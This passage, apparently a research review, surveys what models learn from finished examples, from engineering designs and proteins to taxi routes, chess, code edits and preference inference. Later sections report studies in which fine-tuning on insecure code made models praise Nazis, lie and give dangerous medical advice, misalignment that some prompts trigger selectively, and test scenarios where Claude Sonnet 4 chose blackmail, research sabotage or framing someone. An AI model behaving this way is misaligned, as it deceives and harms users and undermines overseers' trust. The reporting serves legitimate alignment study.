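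The models in these tests are pairs of networks. One generates designs, and the other learns to tell them from real ones, which pushes the first to make its designs more realistic. An older way of using invalid designs is to treat them as more fakes for the second network to reject. Regenwetter and colleagues instead train it to distinguish real, fake and invalid designs, and they reward the generator for variety. They tried both methods on a dozen engineering tasks whose constraints included crash performance for cars, loads for bicycle frames and water flow for hulls. They also tested structures that have to be stiff and light, where a design fails if it contains pieces of material floating free of the rest. These are the shares of generated designs that failed in some of the tasks:

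| Task | Valid designs only | Invalid ones added, older method | Invalid ones added, newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox | 0.33% | 0.02% | 0.07% |
| Welded beam | 1.74% | 0.67% | 0.53% |
| Car in a crash | 4.78% | 1.92% | 3.84% |
| Bicycle frame | 4.77% | 2.85% | 5.46% |
| Stiff, light structure | 32.8% | 15.5% | 14.8% |
| Ship hull | 93.97% | 93.54% | 92.05% |

Results improved on most tasks but hardly at all on the hulls, so giving a model information about failures doesn't guarantee that it can use it. The older method's failure rates were also low partly because it often produced less varied designs.

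The choice of invalid examples also affected the failure rate. For the structures, the researchers first made invalid examples by adding small floating patches to good designs, and the newer method failed 17.6% of the time. Using the rejected output of an ordinary model instead lowered the rate to the 14.8% shown in the table, probably because these near misses mark the boundary of good designs more precisely. However, the check detected only floating pieces, so a structure in one piece could pass and still be too weak.

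Some design collections come from automatic searches that discarded every invalid candidate, because only the good designs seemed worth keeping. The discarded candidates would have helped models recover function.

### What ancestry does to proteins

Selection has filtered natural proteins for what they do, though nobody designed them. A protein is a chain built from 20 common kinds of amino acid, so a language model can learn to predict it as it would predict text. Biologists use such models to estimate fitness, meaning how strongly selection favours a sequence. They expect a mutation to be harmful if it makes the sequence much less probable under the model.

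There is a good argument for this. Under standard models of evolution, a lineage left to evolve for long enough ends up at sequence x with probability

p(x) = exp(βf(x)) / Z

where f(x) is the logarithm of the sequence's fitness, β is a positive constant and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Anyone who knew these long-run probabilities could take logarithms and read off fitness, apart from its scale and starting point.

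Living species haven't evolved separately for that long, though. Weinstein, Amin and colleagues (2022), in *Non-identifiability and the Blessings of Misspecification in Models of Molecular Fitness*, point out that two sequences may be similar because they work especially well or because they share a recent ancestor. They prove that one can't tell which from the sequences alone, however many there are. The proof assumes that the order of the sequences carries no information, which is reasonable when they all come from species alive today. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, such a collection looks exactly like a set of independent draws from some distribution. One can then choose a fitness function that produces this distribution without shared ancestry, and it will explain the data as well as the true history does.

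Suppose mutation A arose long ago in one branch of a family tree, and mutation B arose later within that branch. Neither affects fitness, so in the long run all four combinations should be equally common. But no living species has B without A. The last column shows what a simple model predicts from how common each mutation is, treating the two as independent.

| | Living species | Long run | Simple model |
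|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| A only | 25% | 25% | 37.5% |
| A and B | 25% | 25% | 12.5% |
| B only | 0% | 25% | 12.5% |

A model that fits the living species perfectly gives B alone a probability of zero, as if it were fatal. The simple model fits the data worse but is closer to the truth, because its assumption that the mutations act independently happens to be right. If B were fatal without A, that assumption would be wrong, but the data in the table would be the same.

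Weinstein and colleagues tested whether existing models benefit from fitting the data badly. They used a very flexible statistical method to estimate how well a perfect fit would predict fitness, and compared this with three existing models. The models did significantly better than the perfect fit on 35, 35 and 36 of 37 sets of laboratory measurements. The evidence was weaker for predicting which mutations cause disease in 97 human genes, many of which had only a handful of known cases. One model did better than the perfect fit on 31 genes and worse on 5, another did better on 46 and worse on 4, and the remaining results showed no clear difference.

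They also made one model more flexible in steps so that it could fit the data more closely. As its fit to the data improved, its predictions of fitness generally got worse. A learner that measured its progress by likelihood alone would not detect this decline.

### Larger protein models

Protein models have since grown much larger, but the largest versions are often not the best at predicting fitness. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* that the ESM2 model with 650 million parameters predicts fitness better than the one with 15 billion, and that the xTrimoPGLM model with 3 billion does better than the one with 100 billion.

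Their explanation begins with two extreme models, neither of which can rank mutations. One gives all 20 amino acids the same probability at every position, so every mutation looks harmless. The other gives the natural amino acid a probability of 1 at every position, so every mutation looks fatal. Larger models fit natural proteins more closely, which moves them toward the second extreme.

In experiments on PTEN, a human protein linked to cancer, about 20% of mutations are clearly harmful. A medium-sized ESM2 model with 150 million parameters reproduced this split, and its ranking of mutations had a correlation of 0.55 with their measured effects on growth. The correlation was below 0.3 for the smallest and largest ESM2 models. Across 154 experiments, predictions were best when a model gave the natural amino acids an average probability of around 0.3. Models of all sizes did about equally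 well in that range, so the larger models' worse predictions seem to come from overconfidence and not from size as such.

Two other papers suggest that large models do contain useful information about function. In *Reverse Distillation*, Catrina, Bepler and colleagues (2026) separate what a large model shares with smaller ones from what it adds. They found that the 15-billion-parameter ESM2 model performed best with this treatment. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* describes ProGen3, a family of models with up to 46 billion parameters. In laboratory tests, the larger versions produced viable proteins from a much wider range of families. They also improved more with further training on laboratory measurements, which supply the information about function that the sequences lack.

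More sequences may also help. *Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data* compares models trained on yearly snapshots of a protein database from 2011 to 2024. Predictions of function improved as the database grew, though not every year, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off. This is consistent with the proof, which rules out certainty about fitness but allows better predictions.

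### Learning Manhattan from taxi routes

Routes are a simpler case, because researchers can compare what a model learned with the complete street map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained models on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan. Each training example gave the start, the destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "south-east", but no map. Some models were trained on shortest routes, some on routes that were shortest under slightly altered street lengths, and some on random walks through the streets.

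All the models proposed a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path on 97% of new trips. But a legal next move can be weak evidence. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game of Connect 4 with seven columns of 1,000 spaces each, in which the players continue until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

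To test the models harder, the researchers sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with a random legal one, as if the chosen road were closed. The table gives the share of routes that stayed on real streets. The last column comes from a later study, *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), in which Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined models trained on the same three kinds of route. It gives the share of intersections they could identify from a model's internal numbers with at least 90% accuracy.

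| Training routes | No detours | Detour at 1% of turns | Detour at 10% of turns | Intersections identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 12.7% |
| Nearly shortest | 96% | 52% | 3% | 17.1% |
| Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 99.6% |

The models trained on efficient driving did far worse than the one trained on aimless driving. A shortest route never doubles back or goes round the block, so it shows little about how streets off the route connect. After a detour, the model therefore has little in its training examples to guide it, like the copied driver who has drifted toward the kerb.

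Part of the difference may come from the amount of data, since there were 2.9 million shortest routes, 31 million nearly shortest ones and 91 million random ones. But Vafa and colleagues saw the same pattern in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games failed as soon as they forced it into unusual moves, while one trained on made-up games played almost perfectly. Good players avoid bad positions, so their games show little of what the rules allow in those positions.

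Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's routes implied. The best-known drawing, with streets running in impossible directions and crossing over one another, came from the model trained on random routes, and they concluded that this model was very far from having recovered the street map. Beckmann and colleagues show that this conclusion was wrong, because the model contains an accurate map and uses it. When they edited the model's internal record of the taxi's location, it produced the correct turn for the new location.

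The model fails by losing track of its position. It compresses thousands of intersections into overlapping patterns of numbers, so on long and unusual trips the pattern for a wrong intersection can become more active than the pattern for the right one. The model then proposes a turn that would be legal at the wrong intersection. When Beckmann and colleagues continually strengthened the pattern for the correct intersection, the share of difficult trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

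The claim that the models lack a map is stronger for those trained on efficient routes, though they did learn something about position. Vafa and colleagues could recover the current intersection from the shortest-route model in 91% of examples. Because that figure is a share of examples rather than of intersections, much of it may come from places that many routes pass through. According to Beckmann and colleagues, these models also track the direction of the destination, which is most of what a driver needs on a trip without surprises.

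### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found*, asked whether a model trained to predict planets' positions had also learned Newton's law of gravity. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits very precisely from the fact that they are ellipses, but it took Isaac Newton's laws to explain the orbits and to solve other problems.

The researchers trained the model on simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits accurately even in systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a few examples of the force acting on a planet. Many rules can fit a few examples, so the model's predictions for other cases show which rules it tends to follow. A model that had organised its predictions around gravity should have needed few examples to predict the other forces correctly.

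The model predicted forces poorly, and the formula that best described its predictions was nonsensical and changed with the set of solar systems. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a collection of rules of thumb, each good for a particular task. More data doesn't seem to fix the problem, since *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports the same failure with as many as 20 billion tokens of training data.

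The taxi study gives reason for some caution about what the model contains, because the test here measured what the model did after more training, not how it represents the planets. But the result is the same for a user who wants to move from orbits to forces, whatever the model contains. The model could predict positions without representing forces, so training on positions did not strongly favor learning forces.

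### Playing better than the teachers

Imitation can also produce something better than its examples. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict moves in records of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They prove that low-temperature sampling can cause this, and their experiments support this explanation.

Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable answers. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 it plays each move as often as it predicts the players would, and as T approaches zero it almost always plays the most probable move.

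Suppose three players each find the best move in a certain position 40% of the time. Otherwise each makes a favourite mistake, and the three mistakes are different. A perfect imitator of the group plays the best move 40% of the time and each mistake 20% of the time. At a temperature of 0.25 it plays the best move with probability

0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 3 × 0.2⁴) ≈ 0.84

The model now beats all three players in this position, although it has no information about why the best move is good. In effect the players vote, and the best move wins because their mistakes are spread across different moves.

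If all three players make the same mistake, that mistake gets 60% of the vote, and the imitator finds the best move only about 16% of the time at the same temperature. A good move that none of the players would consider gets no votes at any temperature. At this temperature, the model that wrote the shop's rounding function with truncation in 70% of its attempts and floor in 20% would use truncation more than 99% of the time. The plain errors would almost disappear, but so would the correct treatment of refunds.

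### What a gap in the examples means

Several of these failures occur because the examples don't show why something is missing from them. A mutation may be absent because it is fatal or because no ancestor happened to have it. A turn may be absent because there is no street or because no efficient driver would take it. Broken bicycle frames are absent because somebody removed them, while some good frames are absent because nobody has tried them. Whether a model fits the examples closely or loosely, it treats all these gaps alike.

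Most of the successful models use extra data or an assumption to distinguish gaps in the examples that reflect real limits from gaps that don't. Invalid designs show that some gaps are real limits, laboratory measurements do the same for proteins, and random routes cover streets that efficient drivers skip. The simple protein model relies on an assumption about how mutations combine. Making that assumption is easier than running an experiment, but it works only where the assumption is true.

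The chess model succeeded without such an addition because the best move was already in the games and the players' mistakes were different enough to cancel out. Related proteins, like the shop's 95 copies of one rounding function, are too similar for their flaws to cancel out well.

The orbit model doesn't fit this account. Its examples came from a simulator that followed Newton's laws exactly. They had no shared ancestry that could mislead the model, and nobody had removed the failures. The model only had to predict where the planets would go next, and it learned to do so without learning the law that governs their motion.

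## What does it add to know how or why a thing was made?

Suppose the shop's programmer first truncated amounts, then switched to "floor" the day after a customer complained about a refund. The finished program contains only "floor". Its history would show that somebody had thought about refunds, and a note that read "the customer should keep the half cent" would settle what the rounding was for.

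Most collections of finished work don't record how each piece was made or why. GitHub stores successive versions of many programs, but Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2024), in *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis*, point out that these versions reflect how often programmers save their code, which may not match how they write it or think about it. Researchers have therefore tried to reconstruct the missing steps from the finished work. A reconstruction can make the work easier to learn from, but it can't include the reason for a program, such as a customer's complaint, unless something in the program hints at it.

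### Turning finished programs into edits

The method that Piterbarg and colleagues developed, LintSeq, relies on a linter, a tool that checks code for errors without running it. LintSeq takes a finished program apart as follows:

- It deletes a line at random.
- It runs the linter and deletes any lines that no longer work, until the linter finds no new errors.
- It repeats both steps until nothing is left.

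Reversing these deletions gives a way to write the program from nothing, in which each step adds a few lines and introduces no new errors. For example, if the shop's program has a line that loads Python's mathematics library, deleting that line breaks the line that uses the library's "floor" function, so LintSeq deletes both. In the reversed sequence, the program therefore never uses the library before loading it.

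The researchers applied LintSeq to about 88,900 instructions paired with Python programs and made five edit sequences from each program. They then fine-tuned copies of the same models on either the whole programs or the edits, for the same number of training steps. These are the pass@1 scores of two very small models on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short Python problems:

| Model and test | Trained on whole programs | Trained on edits |
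|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters, HumanEval | 9.1% | 12.8% |
| 400 million parameters, HumanEval | 11.3% | 13.4% |
| 150 million parameters, MBPP | 11.5% | 13.6% |
| 400 million parameters, MBPP | 15.5% | 19.4% |

Each difference is only about as large as its standard error, but all four are in the same direction. Models with 2.6 to 14 billion parameters also gained an average of 1.1 to 4.3 points on four sets of problems. The advantage grew when models could make many attempts, because those trained on edits wrote more varied programs.

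The order of the edits mattered. When the researchers deleted random lines without consulting the linter, the small models' scores were 24% to 30% lower than with LintSeq. But the linter identifies only which lines depend on which others. A program that truncates refunds and one that rounds them down break up into the same steps, so the edits contain no more evidence about refunds than the programs do. The edits also weren't a record of anyone's work, since other AI models had written the programs. And LintSeq only adds lines, so it could not reconstruct the most informative step in the shop's history, when the programmer took out the truncation.

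### Reconstructing the thinking behind a text

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, describe text on the web as the compressed result of a longer thought process. They wanted a language model to learn from text as a person learns from a research paper, by trying to work out how the author arrived at each claim.

They had GPT-4o-mini read mathematical web pages in chunks of about eight sentences and write down the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind each chunk. They then trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the chunks together with these reconstructed thoughts. Every version in the table was trained for 8 billion tokens, and all but the second started from the same 480 million tokens of original text. MATH consists of competition problems and GSM8K of school word problems.

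| Training data | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The original texts, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of different texts | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning steps written in | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The original texts with reconstructed thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Reconstructed thoughts helped more than a much larger amount of real text. But GPT-4o-mini was a far stronger model than TinyLlama, so its thoughts also passed on some of its own knowledge of mathematics. The paraphrases partly control for this, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too. Keeping each thought next to the text it explained also helped, since mixing the thoughts with unrelated chunks lowered the scores to 22.4% and 20.2%.

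Ruan and colleagues then had the small model write its own thoughts, after a first round of training on GPT-4o-mini's. For each chunk of text X, it writes four candidate thoughts and keeps one of them at random. A thought Z has a chance of being kept in proportion to

w = p(Z) × p(X | Z) / q(Z | X)

Here p(Z) is the probability of the thought before the text appears, p(X | Z) is the probability of the text given the thought, and q(Z | X) is the probability that the model proposes the thought after seeing the text. Dividing by q prevents a thought from being favored just because the model proposes it often. The researchers retrained the model on the thoughts it had kept, had it write new ones, and repeated the process. Its scores on MATH rose for at least three rounds.

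Inferring the reason behind a program has the same limit as inferring a resident's wishes from an unbroken vase. If "drop the fractions" and "favour the customer" fit the program equally well, the model's choice between them depends on its estimate of how common each one is in general.

The experiments measured whether the thoughts helped a model solve mathematical problems, not whether the writers actually had them. This may not matter for mathematics, since a valid derivation is useful even if the author found the result another way. However, relying on a plausible but wrong reason for a rounding rule can lead to incorrect refunds.

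Later work has extended the method. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) adds generated thinking after each document and reports gains both for models trained from scratch and for existing models trained further. The thinking tended to be longer for difficult and valuable documents, so more of the training was devoted to them. That could explain part of the gain even if the thoughts were unrelated to what the documents' writers had been thinking. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) instead inserts thoughts at suitable points within the texts, as part of a procedure that spans the middle and final stages of training and teaches models to reason.

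### Paper planes and rice baskets

Psychologists have studied how much less people learn when they see only the finished product. Caldwell and Millen (2009), in *Social Learning Mechanisms and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, asked 700 people in 70 groups to build paper aeroplanes that would fly as far as possible. New members replaced earlier ones one at a time, to imitate generations. Depending on the group, newcomers could watch others fold, look at finished planes or receive instruction. The planes improved over the generations in every condition, so any one of the three sources was enough for improvement.

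Paper planes may be an easy case for learning from a finished object because, as Zwirner and Thornton (2015) note in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, most people have made one before and the creases show how to fold it. In Wasielewski (2014), *Imitation Is Necessary for Cumulative Cultural Evolution in an Unfamiliar, Opaque Task*, people used reeds and clay to build devices that had to bear weight. The devices improved when newcomers could watch the building, but not when they saw only the finished devices. However, those who saw only the finished devices did not find out how much weight they had held.

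Zwirner and Thornton supplied this information in their own experiment. They arranged 180 people in chains of six, gave each person five minutes and 13 kinds of material, and asked them to make a basket that would carry as much rice as possible. The last column leaves out the first basket in each chain because its maker had nobody to learn from.

| What the builders had to learn from | Chains whose last basket carried more than the first | Baskets that broke |
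|---|---|---|
| Finished baskets and how much rice they had carried | 8 of 10 | 14 of 50 |
| Watching earlier members build | 8 of 10 | 10 of 50 |
| Advice from earlier members | 7 of 10 | 1 of 50 |

The increase in how much rice the baskets could carry did not differ significantly between chains. Of the three conditions, only advice made the baskets much sturdier. People who saw only finished baskets copied the materials less closely. When builders knew how well the last basket had performed, they changed more materials after a poor result.

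Those builders still knew much more than a model trained on a collection of programs, because they knew what a basket was for and had a score for each one. A closer human counterpart to the model would be someone who finds a row of baskets without knowing about the rice. The experiment shows that people can often manage without seeing how a thing was made if they know its purpose and how well each example served it, but not that they could have worked out the purpose themselves.

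### Can records of learning teach a model to learn?

In a forum discussion in February 2026, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argued that records of people working would not teach a language model the more general skill of mastering new subjects. His example is a thousand people who spend a month learning category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and keep diaries. He expects a model trained on the diaries to learn category theory, along with typical beginners' misunderstandings. But he doesn't expect it to learn how to learn, at least not well enough to develop a field that nobody has invented yet.

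Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, explains the reason in more detail. When a person or a game-playing program learns, something in it changes permanently, and later changes build on earlier ones over what may be millions of steps. After training, a language model's parameters normally stay fixed. To imitate a learner over a long period, the model would have to reproduce the effects of all those changes just by processing its input text. Byrnes grants that an ideal learner with unlimited computing power could do this but thinks no practical model can. He also says the argument doesn't imply that language models are stupid or will never become superintelligent.

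Byrnes proposes a test in which developers remove everything related to linear algebra from a model's training data, then give the trained model linear algebra textbooks to read and ask it questions that go beyond them. He predicts that it would fail, because each concept in the books makes sense only to someone who already understands several others. One reader replied that the model could write explanations for itself and build on those. Byrnes thinks these notes would only lengthen the textbook, and the model would still have to make sense of all of it again for every word it wrote.

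Nobody had run this test when Byrnes proposed it, but *Introducing talkie* (2026) describes something similar on a small scale. Its developers trained language models only on text from before 1931, which contains no Python. They showed the models some Python functions as examples and then gave them 100 attempts at each HumanEval problem. One model solved a problem that required decoding a cipher that shifts every letter five places along the alphabet. The prompt included the encoding function, and the model's solution was nearly the same function, with "minus 5" in place of "plus 5". The model had used a language that was absent from its training, but this took only one small change to the function it was given, which is far less than extending linear algebra would require.

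Laskin and colleagues trained a model directly on records of learning (*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, 2022). They recorded reinforcement learning programs practising many tasks, from their first clumsy attempts onward, and trained the model to predict each next action. Unlike recordings of experts, these histories show performance improving, so a model can predict the later actions accurately only if it predicts improvement. When the trained model faced new tasks, it improved with practice although its parameters stayed the same.

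Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, obtained similar results with a model that has to find a hidden goal on a nine-by-nine grid. They trained it on about nine tenths of the 81 possible goals and tested it on the rest. They also derive what a perfect model of this kind would do:

π(a | x) = Σ P(M | x) × P(a | x, M)

Here x is everything that has happened so far, a is the next action, and the sum runs over the possible tasks M. The model estimates from x which task it is facing, then acts as the original learning program would have acted at that point in that task.

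Records of learning can therefore teach a procedure for learning, which counts against the broadest version of Byrnes's claim. But the formula covers only tasks of the kind the model trained on, and a new square on a familiar grid is a much smaller change than a new branch of mathematics. Byrnes hesitates to take the 2022 results at face value.

The experiments also show how much a model's performance depends on memory. In one test by Ma and colleagues, the model had to find out which of several options gave the highest reward, and 50 irrelevant steps interrupted it halfway through. A standard model with a short memory lost its earlier results and had to start exploring again. Their model, which keeps a compressed summary of its past, continued where it had left off, even when the interruption lasted 200 steps.

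### The same insecure code, with and without a purpose

The reason behind an example can change what a model learns from it, even when the example stays the same. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on programming requests answered with insecure code. The users hadn't asked for security flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

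A second set of examples contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on security. Models trained on these examples gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. Betley and colleagues suggested that the stated purpose explains the code without the need to assume malice.

Suppose one programmer in a thousand is malicious and always writes insecure code, while the others write it by mistake 5% of the time. A malicious programmer is then 8,000 times as likely as an ordinary one to write three insecure programs in a row without being asked to, so seeing three such programs raises the chance that their author is malicious to about 89%. If the customer had asked for insecure code, both kinds of programmer would have supplied it, and the chance would stay at one in a thousand. A model that has learned from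 human writing how malicious people talk might then also write what such a person would say about medicine or politics.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that the stated purpose did not always prevent misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on the teaching examples, then asked the standard questions both on their own and wrapped in a message about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 7.1% of the wrapped questions on average, and almost none to the unwrapped ones. One model, asked about gender roles, answered that women belong in the kitchen. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 0.3% of the wrapped questions. Versions of GPT-4.1 trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the wrapped questions, so the wrapping alone did not cause the misalignment.

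In GPT-4.1, then, the teaching purpose had largely confined the bad behaviour to prompts that resembled the training examples. The same thing can happen without any stated purpose. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful answers, it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate was 25% when it had to format its answers as Python text.

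They also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour expected. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model was mostly no longer misaligned when the instruction was left out afterwards, but harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could bring the misalignment back. That should not have happened if the model had learned only that evil assistants write insecure code. It seems to have partly associated the behaviour with any instruction of that general form, regardless of its meaning.

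### Bad character or lost training?

One interpretation of these results is that a model trained on unrequested flaws infers a malicious author and takes on that character. This fits the finding that stating a purpose changes the outcome, since the purpose affects what the code implies about its author. Dubiński and colleagues add that a model can learn several characters and switch between them in response to small cues in the prompt.

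Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, offers a rival explanation. Before developers train a language model to be helpful and harmless, it can produce all sorts of text, including harmful text. Fine-tuning on insecure code may simply weaken that training and let the earlier behaviour return.

Giordani compared three versions of one model: the original, the version its developers had trained to follow instructions, and that second version after further training on insecure code. One test used a harmful reply in which an assistant wishes it could kill people who are dangerous to it. The instruction-following version gave this reply a low probability, while the other two gave it higher, nearly equal probabilities. We would expect this if the training on insecure code had returned the model to its earlier state. But the original model can also imitate malicious characters, so a model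 that had newly adopted a malicious character might give such a reply a similar probability.

Giordani also calculated how the same insecure code would change the instruction-following model's parameters when the user had asked for it and when the user had not. The changes often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions, so the purpose affected what the model would learn. The calculation may exaggerate this effect, because Giordani first subtracted the average change. If that average covered both sets of examples, the two sets would tend to fall on opposite sides of it even if both mostly pushed the model the same way. For example, subtracting the average from 5 and 7 leaves −1 and 1.

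These findings make the two explanations less opposed than they first appear. If insecure code erodes earlier training only when nobody asked for it to be insecure, the model must be responding to something about why the code is insecure, and Giordani accepts this. The remaining disagreement is about whether the harmful behaviour is new or was there all along. General erosion also doesn't easily explain a model that behaves well on ordinary questions and badly on questions about a class, because the earlier training would have to have eroded in only one context.

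### Training on stated reasons

Developers have begun deliberately giving models reasons. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave and which it uses to train them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the company was moving away from training the model to follow a simple list of principles. The new document explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially serious cases. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), it applies to the general-access models, and some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it.

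*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic that compare training with and without such reasons. The experiments used fictional scenarios in which a model can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an assistant turned down the temptation. Then they generated new responses with an added instruction. The most successful version of it told the assistant to think carefully about its role, be open about its uncertainty and reject deception. They removed the instruction before training and again kept only responses that turned down the temptation. These responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation.

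| Training examples | Share of cases in which the model took the unethical option |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| The assistant turns down the temptation | 15% |
| It turns down the temptation and is more likely to discuss the ethics | about 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much text | about 1% |
| It advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | about 1% |

The assistant made the same choice in the training examples that led to the 15% and 3% results, so something other than the choice must explain the difference. The reasons are the most likely explanation, but the added instruction could have changed the responses in other ways, such as by making them more cautious or more open. Deleting the reasons from the better responses and training on what remained would be a cleaner test.

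The examples in the last row were less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. They used about 1/28 as much text as the largest set of temptation scenarios but worked just as well, and the resulting model did better in a broader check of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution more closely, and without this step the model still took the unethical option in 19% of cases.

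Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories describe a character's reasons and state of mind as well as its actions. Training on a large set of these documents and stories lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although few if any of them involved blackmail. The comparison was with a model that hadn't had this training, so it doesn't show whether explaining the rules, as Anthropic's revised constitution does, works better than listing them.

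Their results also bear on the idea that models learn characters. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as if part of its training had applied only to a character called Claude. Models trained on the constitution also gave somewhat different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", so a model can evidently learn the reasons someone wants it to have without giving them as its own.

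## Can human intent be separated from human mistakes?

Most finished work comes without an explanation, and some of it contains mistakes. If a shop's program rounds a refund of 234.5 cents to 234, the programmer may have wanted to drop the half cent or may have forgotten to handle negative amounts. A learner that only has to imitate programmers can copy the function, bugs included, without knowing which is true, but one that has to do better than the programmer must decide which features of the program anyone wanted.

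Many rewards can fit the same behaviour even when the learner knows how a person makes choices. The ambiguity is much worse if the learner also has to work out how the person goes wrong.

### Perfect prediction is not enough

In a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner has to find a reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem because it removes every practical difficulty, but he considers it far from solved and thinks it would be tough even if the person were making simple decisions in a toy world.

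The table for the shop's programmer would include both the function she writes, which cuts off the half cent, and what she would say if a customer complained. But the table doesn't mark any entry as a mistake. If her later explanation conflicts with the code, the learner needs some reason to trust one over the other, since people also misreport what they wanted.

A system that follows a table of what the programmer would do performs exactly as well as she does. To do better, it has to depart from the table somewhere, and it needs a model of her errors to determine where. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". Ordinary training doesn't supply one, because it rewards accurate prediction, and a system can predict a bug perfectly without treating it as a bug.

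The chess model that beat the players it learned from and the tool that found bugs by looking for exceptions both treated rare choices as mistakes. Neither is a counterexample, because that assumption is itself a crude error model, which fails when a mistake is common.

### Several explanations of one refund

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle what a person wants. They describe a person as a pair. The reward function R represents what the person wants, and the planner p turns it into behaviour, so p contains all the person's skill, biases and blunders. A pair explains the policy π if

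p(R) = π

Each row of this table explains why the programmer chose 234 cents:

| Planner | Reward for 234 | Reward for 235 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best option | 1 | 0 | 234 |
| Always takes the worst option | −1 | 0 | 234 |
| Follows the policy, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 234 |
| Usually takes the best option, but forgets negative amounts | 0 | 1 | 234 |

The programmer in the top row wants to drop fractions. The one in the second row would rather pay 235 but always does the opposite, and the one in the third has no goal. In the bottom row, as a colleague might suspect, she meant to favour the customer and made a mistake. A planner that ignores its reward is compatible with every possible reward, so the policy alone can't rule out any reward.

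Watching the person in more situations doesn't help. The way the man with the lamp responds to the rewiring shows whether he wants light only if we assume that he acts sensibly. A man who wants darkness and always does the worst thing for his goal would press the switch under the old wiring and stop under the new, just like a sensible man who wants light.

This kind of ambiguity is harmless in physics because, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, one can use either of two theories that make identical predictions in every case. A learner that only has to predict the programmer can likewise use any row of the table, but a learner that has to write a better refund function can't, because what counts as "better" differs from row to row. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier theorem to show that, whatever such a learner does, its loss will be at least half of the worst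 possible loss under some reward that the behaviour allows.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Describing an agent that always does its worst takes only two extra minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward, though such an agent may seem contrived. Every explanation therefore has an opposite of almost the same length.

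The explanation without a goal is also short. In any pair that works, applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no such pair can be much shorter to describe than the policy itself. The goalless explanation only adds "whatever the reward" and a reward of zero to the policy. An explanation that treats the agent as perfectly rational can be just as short if the reward is one point for each action the policy takes, which makes the agent's goal to do exactly what it does.

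Suppose the shortest description of the programmer's policy takes a million bits and the goalless explanation adds 100. The natural explanation also has to specify when she forgets about negative amounts, what she actually wants and how her other biases work. If these details add 1,000 bits, a learner that halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit will rate the natural explanation 2⁹⁰⁰ times less likely than the goalless one.

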